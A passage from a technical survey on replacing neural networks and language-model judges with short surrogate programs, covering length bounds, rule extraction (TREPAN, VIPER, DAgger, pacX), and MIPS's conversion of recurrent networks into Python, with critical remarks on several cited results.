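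If a program may give the wrong yes-or-no answer on a fraction $e$ of $N$ inputs, most functions need about $N(1 - H(e))$ bits, where $H$ is the binary entropy, and none needs much more. For $e = 5\%$, $H(e)$ is about 0.286, so 1,000 inputs need about 714 bits. Allowing 50 mistakes shortens the program by about 286 bits because the programmer can choose which inputs to get wrong. With 100 inputs, the program needs only about 71 bits, so for functions without a pattern, program length shrinks in proportion to the number of inputs.

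Rao states a much stricter limit, that for nearly all functions on $N$ inputs, any program even slightly shorter than $N$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because a program that stores the first 90% of the answers and outputs "no" for the rest takes about $0.9N$ bits and is typically wrong on only about 5% of inputs. Rao's proof multiplies the number of programs by the chance that a given program is wrong on less than a quarter of the inputs, and treats the product as tiny. The product is tiny only for programs of up to about $0.18N$ bits.

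A trained network's answers follow patterns, or it would not do well on new data. For real networks, the count is therefore an upper limit on program length, not a prediction of it. The limit falls as the task narrows because a program can always list the answers, and a narrower task has fewer to list. However, the limit leaves out the code that looks up the answers. The answers for the twelve months fit into 12 bits, but the line of Python that reproduces them has 74 characters because it has to recognise the names.

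Rao derives a similar limit for networks with numerical inputs and outputs. If the output cannot change faster than some fixed rate, a programmer can divide the input space into cells small enough that the output barely varies within each, and store one number per cell. With eight inputs and ten cells along each, the program stores 100 million numbers. If the task's inputs all lie near a two-dimensional surface, the number needed may be closer to hundreds.

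Restricting the task to a small neighbourhood also shortens the program. Halving the neighbourhood's width in all eight directions divides the number of cells by 256. Rao claims a bigger saving, with program length growing only as the logarithm of the neighbourhood's radius, but the proof counts only the code that finds the right cell, not the numbers stored in the cells. The claim holds when the neighbourhood is so small that a single number is accurate enough for all of it.

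### Several tasks in one program

A program for several tasks can simply combine one program per task with a dispatcher, which is code that recognises the task and calls the right program. With no errors allowed, this gives

$$\max_i L(f, D_i, 0) \;\le\; L(f, D_{\text{all}}, 0) \;\le\; \sum_i L(f, D_i, 0) + \text{dispatcher}$$

The dispatcher is short if the tasks are easy to tell apart, such as arithmetic problems and questions about months. It can be longer than all the other programs combined if the tasks differ only in meaning. Yao and colleagues describe a softer version that averages several local surrogates, with weights that depend on the input. They recommend reporting the share of test cases in which the local fit is acceptable.

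A program for several tasks can be much shorter than the separate programs combined if the tasks share code. Suppose ten tasks all need the same 300-bit routine for reading the input, and each needs another 100 bits of its own. A program for one task takes 400 bits, and a program for all ten takes 1,300 plus the dispatcher. Narrowing from ten tasks to one therefore cuts the length by about 70%, rather than the 90% it would be if the tasks shared no code. Someone who wants to understand all ten tasks is better off reading the combined program, because the ten separate programs total 4,000 bits.

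*Harmonizing Program Induction with Rate-Distortion Theory* (Zhou, Nagy and Wu, 2024) tested shared code in simulations with melodies. One system wrote a program for each melody independently, while another saved useful pieces of code in a library for later melodies. The system with the library made fewer errors for the same program length and search effort. As with the calendar library, the measured length of its programs depends on what the library already contains.

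### When a narrower task needs a longer program

Suppose a network answers 0 on 950 easy inputs, and on 50 hard inputs it answers 1 for half and 0 for the rest. All 1,000 inputs are equally likely. A program that always answers 0 is wrong on 25 inputs, or 2.5%. If the permitted error is 5%, this program is good enough, and hardly any program could be shorter.

If the task is narrowed to the 50 hard inputs and the permitted error stays at 5%, the constant program no longer qualifies, because it is wrong on half of them. If the network's answers on these inputs follow no pattern, the counting formula gives a length of around 36 bits, so the program is longer even though the task is twenty times smaller. The constant program met the error limit on the broad task only because the easy inputs far outnumbered the hard ones. Yao and colleagues describe the same problem in statistical models, where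 a dominant group can determine the fit at the expense of a minority.

The error on a sub-task does have a limit. If a program's overall error is $e$ and the sub-task has probability $p$, the program can be wrong on at most a share $e/p$ of the sub-task. Writing $D_S$ for the distribution of inputs within the sub-task, this means

$$L(f, D_S, e/p) \le L(f, D, e)$$

In the example, $e/p$ is 2.5% divided by 5%, or 50%, which equals the constant program's error rate on the hard inputs. A researcher who knows only the overall error would need it to be at most 0.25%, or two mistakes in 1,000 inputs, to be sure that the error on the hard inputs is at most 5%. When $p$ is smaller than $e$, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

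This problem comes from averaging the error over inputs. The researcher can instead limit the largest error on any single input, which makes sense for numerical outputs. A program that meets this limit on the whole task also meets it on every part, so narrowing the task never makes the shortest such program longer.

### Program length as a rate-distortion problem

The trade-off between length and error also arises in data compression. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits needed to transmit a message while keeping the expected error, called distortion, below a limit. For a surrogate, the program corresponds to the transmitted bits, and its disagreement with the network corresponds to the distortion.

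Shannon's theory concerns averages over random messages, but a researcher usually has one particular network. Vereshchagin and Vitányi study individual bit strings. If the string lists a network's yes/no answers on $N$ equally likely inputs, their rate-distortion function is essentially $L(f, D, e)$, apart from the length of the code that finds an input's place in the list.

For random strings, the required length falls smoothly as the permitted error $e$ rises, following $N(1 - H(e))$. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that individual strings can behave very differently. One of their examples, scaled to a million answers, needs about 730,000 bits for an exact program. Allowing one answer in six to be wrong reduces this to about 82,000 bits, but allowing one in three to be wrong reduces it almost no further. A tolerance that greatly shortens the surrogate for one network may therefore not shorten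 the surrogate for another.

They also describe an experiment on a picture of a cross with added noise. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. The error fell quickly up to about 250 bits and more slowly after that, and the compressed picture at about 250 bits was the clean cross with three wrong pixels. If a surrogate's error also starts to fall more slowly beyond some program length, the code added after that could be listing exceptions rather than capturing rules.

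In practice, the curve also depends on how extensively someone searches for programs. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, errors fell both when programs could be longer and when the system could try more candidates. Comparing a broad task with a narrow one under the same time limit may therefore lead a researcher to overestimate how much narrowing shortens the best program.

### A guarantee for the sampled inputs

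The pacX tool finds its formulas by syntax-guided synthesis. In this method, the user supplies constraints on what the program must do and a grammar of the expressions it may contain, and a solver searches for a program that satisfies both. In pacX, the constraints are examples of the model's inputs and outputs.

The tool repeats two steps. A synthesiser proposes a formula that fits all the examples collected so far, and a verifier tests the formula on new inputs drawn at random from $D$. If the formula and the model disagree on an input inside the chosen region, the verifier adds that input to the examples and the synthesiser tries again. To be accepted, the $i$-th formula has to pass this many tests without a mistake:

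$$|T_i| = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,(i \ln 2 - \ln \delta) \right\rceil$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of wrongly accepting a formula. If both are 5%, the first formula has to pass 74 tests and the fifth has to pass 130.

A formula with an error of at least $\varepsilon$ passes each test with probability at most $1 - \varepsilon$, so it passes all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{|T_i|}$, which is no more than $\delta/2^i$. These probabilities add up to less than $\delta$ over all attempts. If the process ends, the formula is therefore "probably approximately correct", which in this example means that its error is below 5% with at least 95% confidence. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it applies to networks of any size.

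The guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the test inputs. Neider and Ghosh also count mistakes as a share of all inputs, not of those inside the chosen region, so the guarantee within the region weakens as the region shrinks. If the region contains a tenth of all inputs, a formula with an error of just under 5% could be wrong on nearly half of the region. Counting errors this way avoids the problem with the 50 hard inputs, because shrinking the region can only remove mistakes.

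The guarantee also requires the process to finish. Neider and Ghosh prove that it finishes if the grammar allows only finitely many formulas, or if a perfect formula exists and the synthesiser always proposes the smallest formula that fits. In their tests on neural networks trained on three standard datasets, pacX reached its five-minute limit on all three before finishing, so none of its formulas carried the guarantee. When time ran out, the formulas had six or seven conditions on average and accuracies of 0.69, 0.85 and 0.89. Without a grammar that imposed a standard form, the formulas were much longer, and on two of the three datasets they were also less accurate.

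### Mimic programs

In *Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, Bjørner, Judson and colleagues come closest to measuring how program length depends on task size. They define a mimic program as a formula in a given grammar that gives the same answer as the network on every input in a chosen set. Its size corresponds to $L(f, D, 0)$ with $D$ limited to that set, except that the solver may not find the shortest formula. They varied the number of inputs in the set and recorded the size of the program.

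The first network distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST dataset with 99% accuracy, using about 34,000 parameters. The grammar for mimic programs allows only if-then-else statements that compare the brightness of two pixels, such as "if pixel (4,2) is darker than pixel (4,3), answer 7, otherwise 1". Brightening the whole image evenly therefore doesn't change a program's answer.

To match the network on 100 images, mimic programs used 13 of the 784 pixels on average, and ordinary decision trees used 51. The trees used more partly because each of their tests can only compare one pixel with a fixed number. Even so, using 51 pixels takes at least 51 tests, or about one for every two images, which is surprisingly many for such an easy distinction. The way the researchers trained the trees may explain part of this.

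Programs built from only 40 images agreed with the network on about 90% of images from the whole dataset. The two digits are about equally common, so a program that always gave the same answer would agree on only about 50%. But the researchers checked each program on just 10 images and averaged over 10 runs. If 90 of 100 checks succeed, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%, which is too wide to show small differences between programs.

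The second network, with 722 parameters, predicts diabetes from eight medical measurements. The grammar compares each measurement with a few fixed values, such as its quartiles. Program size grew in proportion to the number of patients matched, and mimic programs were no smaller than decision trees. The counting argument predicts such growth for answers without a pattern. If the network followed a short rule that the grammar could express, the growth should stop once the solver found that rule. The network may not follow a short rule, or its rule may need thresholds that the grammar lacks.

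Bjørner and colleagues note that adding examples does not always make a program more complicated. In a small demonstration, one pixel comparison separates a 7 from a 1. When they add another 1, that comparison fails, but a different single comparison works for all three images. This is consistent with the general result that the shortest program for all three images can be as short as the one for the first two, but never shorter. The demonstration also shows how easily a short rule can fit a few inputs by accident. On the diabetes data, programs did get longer as examples were added.

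The researchers also compared local and global programs for the diabetes network. They built local programs from the 20 or 40 patients most similar to a chosen patient, and global programs from the same number of randomly selected patients. The local programs agreed with the network slightly more often on similar patients, while the global ones did slightly better when the test covered the 240 nearest patients or more. The description of this test can't be quite right, because the stated test set is a fifth of the 768 patients, or about 154, which is fewer than 240. The comparison concerns fidelity more than length, because both kinds of program had to match the same number of patients.

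These experiments vary the number of inputs, which is not quite the same as varying the task, because forty random images of 1s and 7s are still a sample of the broad task. A more direct test would compare programs for all 1s and 7s with programs for a narrower set, such as only upright 1s and 7s, at the same fidelity.

### Later measurements

Since then, language models have taken over some of the search, as in the programs that Hayes and colleagues synthesise for attention heads. The clearest measurements of size come from hardware design, where every saved component counts. Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues (2024), in *ReducedLUT*, start from networks whose neurons are lookup tables. They compare compression that preserves every table entry with compression that may change entries the training data never reach. The network and the basic compression method stay the same, so the difference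 shows the effect of narrowing:

| Network | All entries preserved | Unreached entries free | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle jets, small | 3,299 | 2,786 | 16% |
| Particle jets, large | 61,278 | 58,409 | 5% |
| Handwritten digits | 51,831 | 47,484 | 8% |

The figures are counts of physical lookup tables on the chip. The method guarantees exact agreement on the training data, and accuracy on test data changed by at most 0.01 percentage points. The savings are modest, but the method lets only the entries within each table vary and keeps the network's structure. A program written from scratch could take fuller advantage of the narrower task.

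Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, convert whole language models into logic circuits for a single task. The models are DistilGPT2 and a shortened BERT, both trained to sort tweets by emotion. Combinations of features that never occur in the training data are again treated as don't cares. The DistilGPT2 circuit takes 47.9 million bits, compared with 655.3 million for the network, and the BERT circuit 29.3 million, compared with 535.7 million.

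These circuits are 14 and 18 times smaller than the networks, but their outputs match the networks' on only 71% and 75% of test tweets. A simple model that adds up a weight for each word piece matches on 65% and 69%. Much of the reduction may therefore come from tolerating errors rather than from narrowing the task. Li and colleagues also fit the circuits only to examples that the networks classify correctly, so they aim for accuracy as much as fidelity.

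Most of each circuit is a table that translates word pieces into codes, so the BERT circuits for five different tasks, from judging film reviews to recognising paraphrases, are all nearly the same size. Counting only the active part of the vocabulary reduces their average size from 29.2 to 11.2 million bits, regardless of the rule the network applies to those words.

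## Programs synthesised from a network's inputs and outputs

Knowing that a short program exists does not show how to find it. The oldest search method needs no access to the network's weights. Researchers record the network's outputs for chosen inputs and look for code that produces the same outputs. This code is a behavioural surrogate.

### The black-box procedure

Suppose that someone wants a program that imitates a language model's advice on whether to buy a house, given only the price, the floor area and the distance to a school. The work has six steps:

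1. Choose the task distribution, which here means the exact wording of the prompt and the range of each number.
2. Query the network on a few hundred random houses and record its answers.
3. Fix a programming language, such as if-statements that compare a number with a threshold.
4. Search that language for a program that matches the recorded answers. A solver can do this, or an algorithm that grows a decision tree, or a second language model that writes candidate programs.
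5. Run the best program on new houses. Wherever it disagrees with the network, add the house and the network's answer to the records, then search again.
6. Compare the remaining programs on held-out queries, which played no part in the search, and keep the best.

Step 5 matters because random inputs rarely fall close to the network's thresholds. If the model stops recommending houses at $150,000, the program stops at $160,000, and prices range evenly up to $1 million, the model and the program disagree on at most 1% of houses. A hundred random queries would miss the difference more than a third of the time. Querying near the suspected threshold would reveal it quickly, but those queries don't follow the task distribution, so they can't be used to estimate fidelity.

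Step 6 can overestimate how well the chosen program matches the network. If ten programs each match the network on 80% of inputs and make unrelated errors, the best of them will typically score about 86% on 100 held-out queries, purely by luck. The chosen program therefore needs a final test on fresh queries. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) includes such a test. A language model proposes programs from 100 labelled examples, another 100 are used for validation, and 10,000 more are used for the test. The labels are correct answers, but a network's answers could be used instead.

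A language model also uses prior knowledge in the search. Given 100 examples of prime and non-prime numbers, each 100 digits long, GPT-5 Thinking began with simple rules about digits and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for recognising primes. It can't have inferred that algorithm from 100 examples alone. Prior knowledge helps greatly when the target follows a textbook rule, but it could bias the surrogate towards that rule when the network has learned something slightly different.

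### Growing a tree from queries

Early methods for extracting rules from neural networks searched directly for rules that hold for the network. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994) instead treated extraction as a learning problem, because a network can label any number of examples. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes their next system, TREPAN, which grows a decision tree by querying the network for labels.

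An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of data as the tree grows, because every split divides the training examples between two branches. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the current node and has the network label them, so each split uses at least 1,000 examples. It draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data. This ignores correlations and can produce combinations that never occur, like the non-breathing, milk-giving animals in pacX's tests.

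The algorithm next expands the node with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where $\text{reach}(n)$ is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node $n$, and $\text{fidelity}(n)$ is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that receives 40% of inputs at 95% fidelity accounts for 2 percentage points of disagreement. A node that receives 10% at 70% fidelity accounts for 3, so TREPAN expands it first. Growth stops when every remaining node almost certainly contains a single class, or when the tree has 15 internal nodes.

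Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures:

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Network's mistakes that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

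With two classes, the tree and the network agree whenever both are wrong, so their accuracies and the fidelity determine how many mistakes they share. The heart-disease tree reproduces nearly all of its network's mistakes, but the promoter tree reproduces fewer than half, despite a fidelity of 85.7%. Shared mistakes do not prove that a tree imitates its network, since some patients may be hard for any model to classify.

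TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than trees learned directly from the data by C4.5, a standard algorithm, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes and C4.5's averaged 155. Part of this difference arises because a single TREPAN split can test whether at least $m$ of $n$ conditions hold. The gap is smaller when conditions are counted instead of nodes, at 36 against 155. On the other three tasks, TREPAN's trees contained more conditions than C4.5's.

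### Why control tasks are harder

A program that steers a car influences its own next input, unlike one that classifies patients. If it lets the car drift further to the right than the network would, the car reaches a part of the road that the network never visited, and the network's recorded outputs don't show how to get back.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs on a share $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. About $T\epsilon$ mistakes would occur anyway, and each can lead to mistakes on up to $T$ later steps. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if errors don't affect later steps, and up to 10 if they do.

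Their remedy, DAgger, is to let the learner act, have the expert label every state the learner reaches, and retrain on all the data collected so far. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as answering the question "Do I agree with the learner's action?" and supplying a better action if not.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, where a simple linear controller learned to steer from a human expert's demonstrations. More laps by the expert did not help, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 new labels each. In a Super Mario game, a controller trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance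 and never showed how to get free.

If the learner has an error rate of $\epsilon$ on its own states, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. The proof that DAgger reaches a low error rate assumes a convex loss, which rules out decision trees and programs with if-statements, so the method is a heuristic for those. The experts in these experiments were a person and a planning algorithm, but a trained network works well as the expert because it can label any number of states.

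### Searching near a sketch

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a neural network as the expert and a readable program as the learner. They trained the network to drive a simulated racing car from 29 sensor readings. They also wrote a sketch, a grammar that fixes the program's general form and leaves the details to the search. It allows if-statements that choose between PID controllers, which correct a reading according to its current error, accumulated error and rate of change.

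The search looks at programs with a structure similar to the current one and picks the program whose actions are closest to the network's. That program drives a lap, the network labels the states it reached, and the search resumes with the extra data. It stops when the driving score no longer improves. One resulting program sets the acceleration $a$ from the engine speed $r$:

$$a = 3.97\,(r^{*} - r_t) + 0.01\sum_{i=0}^{4}(r^{*} - r_{t-i}) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

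The target speed $r^{*}$ is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The program ignores the other 27 sensors.

Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. These are the average lap times on two tracks, in minutes and seconds:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program from the full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
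| Program without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | none |
| Program found without new labels | none | none |
| Program found without the sketch | none | none |

"None" means that 12 hours of searching produced no program that could complete the race. Labels from the network's own laps were therefore not enough to find one on either track. The full method's program is 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one.

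On the easier track, the program also steers more smoothly than the network, with a steering standard deviation of 0.13 compared with 0.60. Verma and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage for driving, but it makes the program a less faithful surrogate, because a reader of the program would not learn how much the network's steering varies. They report lap times and driving scores but no agreement rate.

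### Weighting the states that matter

Some disagreements reduce performance more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, illustrate this with a corridor. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always goes left matches the best policy in all but one of the states it visits but receives no reward, while one that always goes right receives almost the full reward despite matching the best policy in only one state.

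Their algorithm, VIPER, extends DAgger to take account of these costs. Many networks trained by reinforcement learning estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. VIPER gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward if the network chooses the action. The weight is large where the worst action would be a disaster and close to zero where all actions lead to much the same result. In each round, the current tree plays, the network labels the states, and a standard algorithm fits a new tree to a sample in which states appear in proportion to their weights. At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all rounds.

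On the Atari game Pong, VIPER found a tree with 769 nodes that achieved a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. VIPER's trees are probably smaller because its weights in effect narrow the task distribution to the states that affect the score, so the trees can differ from the network on other states.

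Tree size also depends heavily on the task. A tree with three nodes can balance a pole on a cart, but one that controls a simulated running robot has 9,757 nodes, too many to read. Even at that size, it earns slightly less reward than the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance.

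The Pong network takes screen images as input, but the tree receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. The tree therefore can't show how the network locates the ball, or what the network does if it misidentifies something else as the ball. A tree can also get a perfect score and still behave differently from the network. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree won every test game, but a solver found a starting position from which the tree misses the ball. The original network did not fail from that position.

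*MoËT* (2019), which imitates networks with mixtures of small trees, measures reward and fidelity separately. *ORCAID* (2026), a rule-based method for imitating control networks, also adds language models' ratings of how understandable, verifiable and trustworthy two surrogates are. Jacovi and Goldberg would regard such ratings as evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

A surrogate can also reproduce its network's failures. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the racing experiments with 25 random seeds on each of five tracks. The networks crashed on 24% of seeds on the easiest track and 92% on the hardest, and the sketch-based programs and VIPER's trees crashed at exactly the same rates. On Aalborg, the median lap took 101 seconds for the network, 111 for the tree and 163 for the sketch-based program. Verma, Le and colleagues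 call the performance lost in imitation the distillation gap.

PROPEL starts from a simple hand-written controller. It repeatedly trains a neural correction to the current program and then searches for a new program that imitates the two combined. On the hardest track, this reduced the crash rate from 92% to 16%. But the network being imitated changes in every round, so the final program is no longer a surrogate for the original network.

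### Code explanations of language models

*Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford course project by Tey and Jiang, applies the black-box procedure to language models. Most of their targets were known programs used in place of a language model, so that they could check the results exactly. The eleven programs included rock-paper-scissors, a triangle classifier and a grade calculator. Tey and Jiang replaced the output labels with neutral words to make the programs harder to recognise.

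In one experiment, Tey and Jiang gave a small code-writing model (1.5 billion parameters) examples of a target's inputs and outputs and trained it to write a matching Python function. They used reinforcement learning, with the share of matching cases as the reward. The average share of test cases matched rose from 0.64 to 0.91, and five programs reached 1.00.

The 0.91 is optimistic because it uses the best training step for each target. The model also appears to have trained on the same eleven targets, with eight attempts at each per step for 100 steps. That makes the training a form of search. A fairer baseline would let the untrained model write 800 programs for each target and keep the best one.

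In a second experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters chose its own test inputs over at most five turns. Training on 96 other programs raised its average on the eleven targets from 0.28 to 0.61, again counting only the best turn for each target. The trained model tested more boundary cases, such as zero, negative numbers and empty lists. Tey and Jiang attribute the gap between 0.91 and 0.61 to the difficulty of choosing informative inputs. That is plausible, but the experiments also used different models and training targets.

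Some of these scores may mean very little. The untrained code model scored 0.34 on rock-paper-scissors, where a program that always gives the same result would match a third of cases if every pair of moves is equally likely. On a character-counting task, the untrained model scored 0.69 with 10, 25 or 50 examples, and the trained model in the second experiment also scored 0.69. Perhaps one simple program achieves that score without doing much counting.

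The grade calculator was the hardest target in the first experiment, at 0.52. The model usually found the right structure but misplaced the thresholds, for example by putting the boundary between A and B at 90 instead of 93. Ninety is a common boundary in American schools, so the model may have relied on that convention even where the examples contradicted it.

Tey and Jiang then turned to a real language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it the cost, floor area and distance to school of 100 houses and asked whether to buy. The program they found is:

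`return "yes" if cost < 150000 and sqft > 1000 and distance > 0.2 else "no"`

The program matched Gemini's answers on 87 of 100 held-out houses (95% confidence interval about 79% to 92%). Tey and Jiang conclude that Gemini applies a rule with these specific thresholds, but they don't report how often it answered "no". If it did so for 87 of the 100 houses, a program that always outputs "no" would match just as well. This is plausible because the synthesised program outputs "yes" only when three conditions hold. If the prices were spread evenly up to $1 million, for example, it would output "no" at least 85% of the time.

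Even a high kappa would not show that the thresholds are correct, because a rule based on price per square foot might fit equally well. The condition that the school be more than 0.2 units away is odd enough to need its own test, such as holding the cost and floor area fixed, varying only the distance, and seeing whether the network's answer changes.

The other prompt gave Gemini two numbers and told it to pick its favourite. The program `return lst[1]`, which always picks the second, matched Gemini's choice in 72% of cases. Because the program always gives the same answer, its kappa is zero if the possible answers are "first" and "second". A model that ignored order would pick the second of two random numbers about half the time, and the confidence interval of roughly 63% to 80% excludes 50%. Gemini evidently favours the second position, but the program doesn't predict when Gemini will choose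 the first.

Both results also come from narrow tasks, each with a single prompt format and two or three numbers as input. A buyer would normally mention a city, a budget or a family, and any of these could change the thresholds. Tey and Jiang acknowledge that real models may behave randomly or in ways that no short program captures. Randomness alone limits fidelity. If a model answers "yes" to the same question 80% of the time, a program that always gives one answer can match it at most 80% of the time.

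### Code written for the score

The search loop also works when the goal is a high task score. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), a language model writes and revises control programs for 27 tasks, from Blackjack to simulated walking robots, and the loop keeps a revision only if it scores higher. The best programs, by Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.204 for the starting programs and 0.656 for small neural networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Five of the ten language models wrote programs that beat PPO's average.

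These programs were written without using the PPO networks, so a reader can learn from the winning code how to do the task, but nothing about how the networks do it.

Zheng and colleagues call the method distillation because they regard the language model as the teacher, and they have some evidence that its knowledge ends up in the program. When GLM-5.3 ran all the experiments, programs proposed by the two stronger teachers averaged 0.718 and 0.705, and those proposed by the two weaker ones averaged 0.642 and 0.646. Most of the improvement also tended to come at once. In the median run, the first successful revision provided 91% of the total gain, as we would expect if the teacher already knew a good strategy. But the acceptance test never compares the program's actions with those the language model would choose if it played the game itself. The same loop would become a search for surrogates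 if it rewarded agreement with those actions instead of the task score.

### Turning a language model's judgements into code

Many companies and researchers use language models as judges, for instance to decide which of two answers is better. Because calling a model on every item is expensive, several groups have replaced the calls with programs.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) does this for search results. For each search topic, Claude Opus 5.5 writes three programs that grade every document, and the document's final grade is the average of the three, rounded down. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program checks whether a passage mentions the organisation and whether a sentence about its founding contains 1865 or 1878. This task is very narrow, and much of the program's information about the topic is those two dates, which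 the language model supplied. Writing the programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, and grading then requires no model calls.

On three of the seven test collections, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it judged the documents itself. This agreement measures task accuracy, not fidelity to Sonnet's judgements.

The same gap appears in Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), *Codifying the Judge*, whose system PAJAMA prompts a language model to write code for the logic it would use to compare two answers. The system keeps fewer than 20 of 80 candidate programs, based on how well they predict known preferences. As a committee, these programs are right in 78.11% of cases, compared with 85.72% for GPT-5 Thinking. Given only these accuracies, the committee and GPT-5 Thinking could disagree on anywhere from 8% to 36% of cases. The programs also start from a model's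 description of its own reasoning, which may not match how it judges. PAJAMA can send uncertain cases back to a language model, which improves accuracy but means that the readable code doesn't decide the hardest cases.

*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to venture capital. A language model writes rules for screening company founders, and statistical tests decide which to keep. These rules, too, have to predict success rather than match the model's verdicts.

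Two medical projects fit surrogates to a model's own answers. In Liu and Yang's audit, GPT-6 Astra's formulas matched 28 of the 32 clinical models more closely than the analyst's formulas did. About a fifth of the terms in a typical formula multiplied two variables, which let the formula capture some interactions between risk factors. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) fits surrogates to a language model's medical predictions to expose the model's biases and errors. Selecting programs by their accuracy on real patients would defeat that purpose.

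## Programs extracted from the weights and activations of small networks

A program found from inputs and outputs alone may reach the same answers as a network by different steps. Researchers with access to the network can also guide the search with its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This evidence can help them argue that the program follows the network's own steps as well as matching its answers. Most of this work is on small networks trained on a single task, whereas Hayes and colleagues replace attention heads in pretrained language models with programs.

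### What a mechanistic surrogate claims

As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) puts it, rule extraction often asks whether a compact program can summarise a network's behaviour, while mechanistic interpretability asks which algorithm the network implements. The difference is easiest to state for a network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Suppose the network updates its internal state $h$ with a function $f$, and a program updates its variables with a function $F$. The program mirrors the network if some fixed decoding $\varphi$ turns the network's state into the program's variables so that

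$$\varphi(f(h, x)) = F(\varphi(h), x)$$

for every state $h$ and input $x$ that occur on the task. In words, running the network for one step and then decoding its state gives the same result as decoding first and then running the program for one step.

The decoding $\varphi$ has to be simple. If it could be arbitrarily complicated, it could do the computation itself, and almost any program with the right outputs would pass.

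Access to the internal state also makes the search easier. A behavioural search can test a candidate program only by its final output, so it has to find the whole program at once. Once researchers know which variables the network uses, they can search for each variable's update rule separately.

### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this approach in a system called MIPS. MIPS first trains recurrent networks of many sizes on the task. A recurrent network reads a sequence item by item and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS keeps the smallest network it finds that is 100% accurate on 65,536 test sequences.

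The hidden state of a trained network usually looks random. Stretching or rotating it leaves the outputs unchanged if the surrounding weights change to compensate, so training can end in any one of many equivalent versions. MIPS converts the network to a version in which the components of the hidden state interact as little as possible, and rounds weights within 0.01 of a whole number.

This step can change the program a lot. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has read, MIPS without the step produces code full of constants such as 198 and 483. With the step, the code stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them. The two programs differ essentially in the coordinates they use for the network's hidden state. Different programs can therefore match the network's internals perfectly, and MIPS uses this step to produce one that is easier to read.

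The tasks involve only bits and whole numbers, so the hidden states tend to form tight clusters. MIPS uses an "integer autoencoder" to work out which whole numbers the clusters represent. If one component of the state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, which the program can use instead. If the clusters represent bits, MIPS tries every way of labelling them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible labellings grows from 24 for two bits to more than 20 trillion for four.

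The network is now a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and a table listing the next state for every combination of state and input. The last step is symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that reproduce the table. MIPS inserts these formulas into a Python loop.

For a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which represent two bits. One is the output digit `a` and the other is the carry `b`. With two new input digits `c` and `d` at each step, the table for each bit has only 16 rows, and MIPS finds these formulas:

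```
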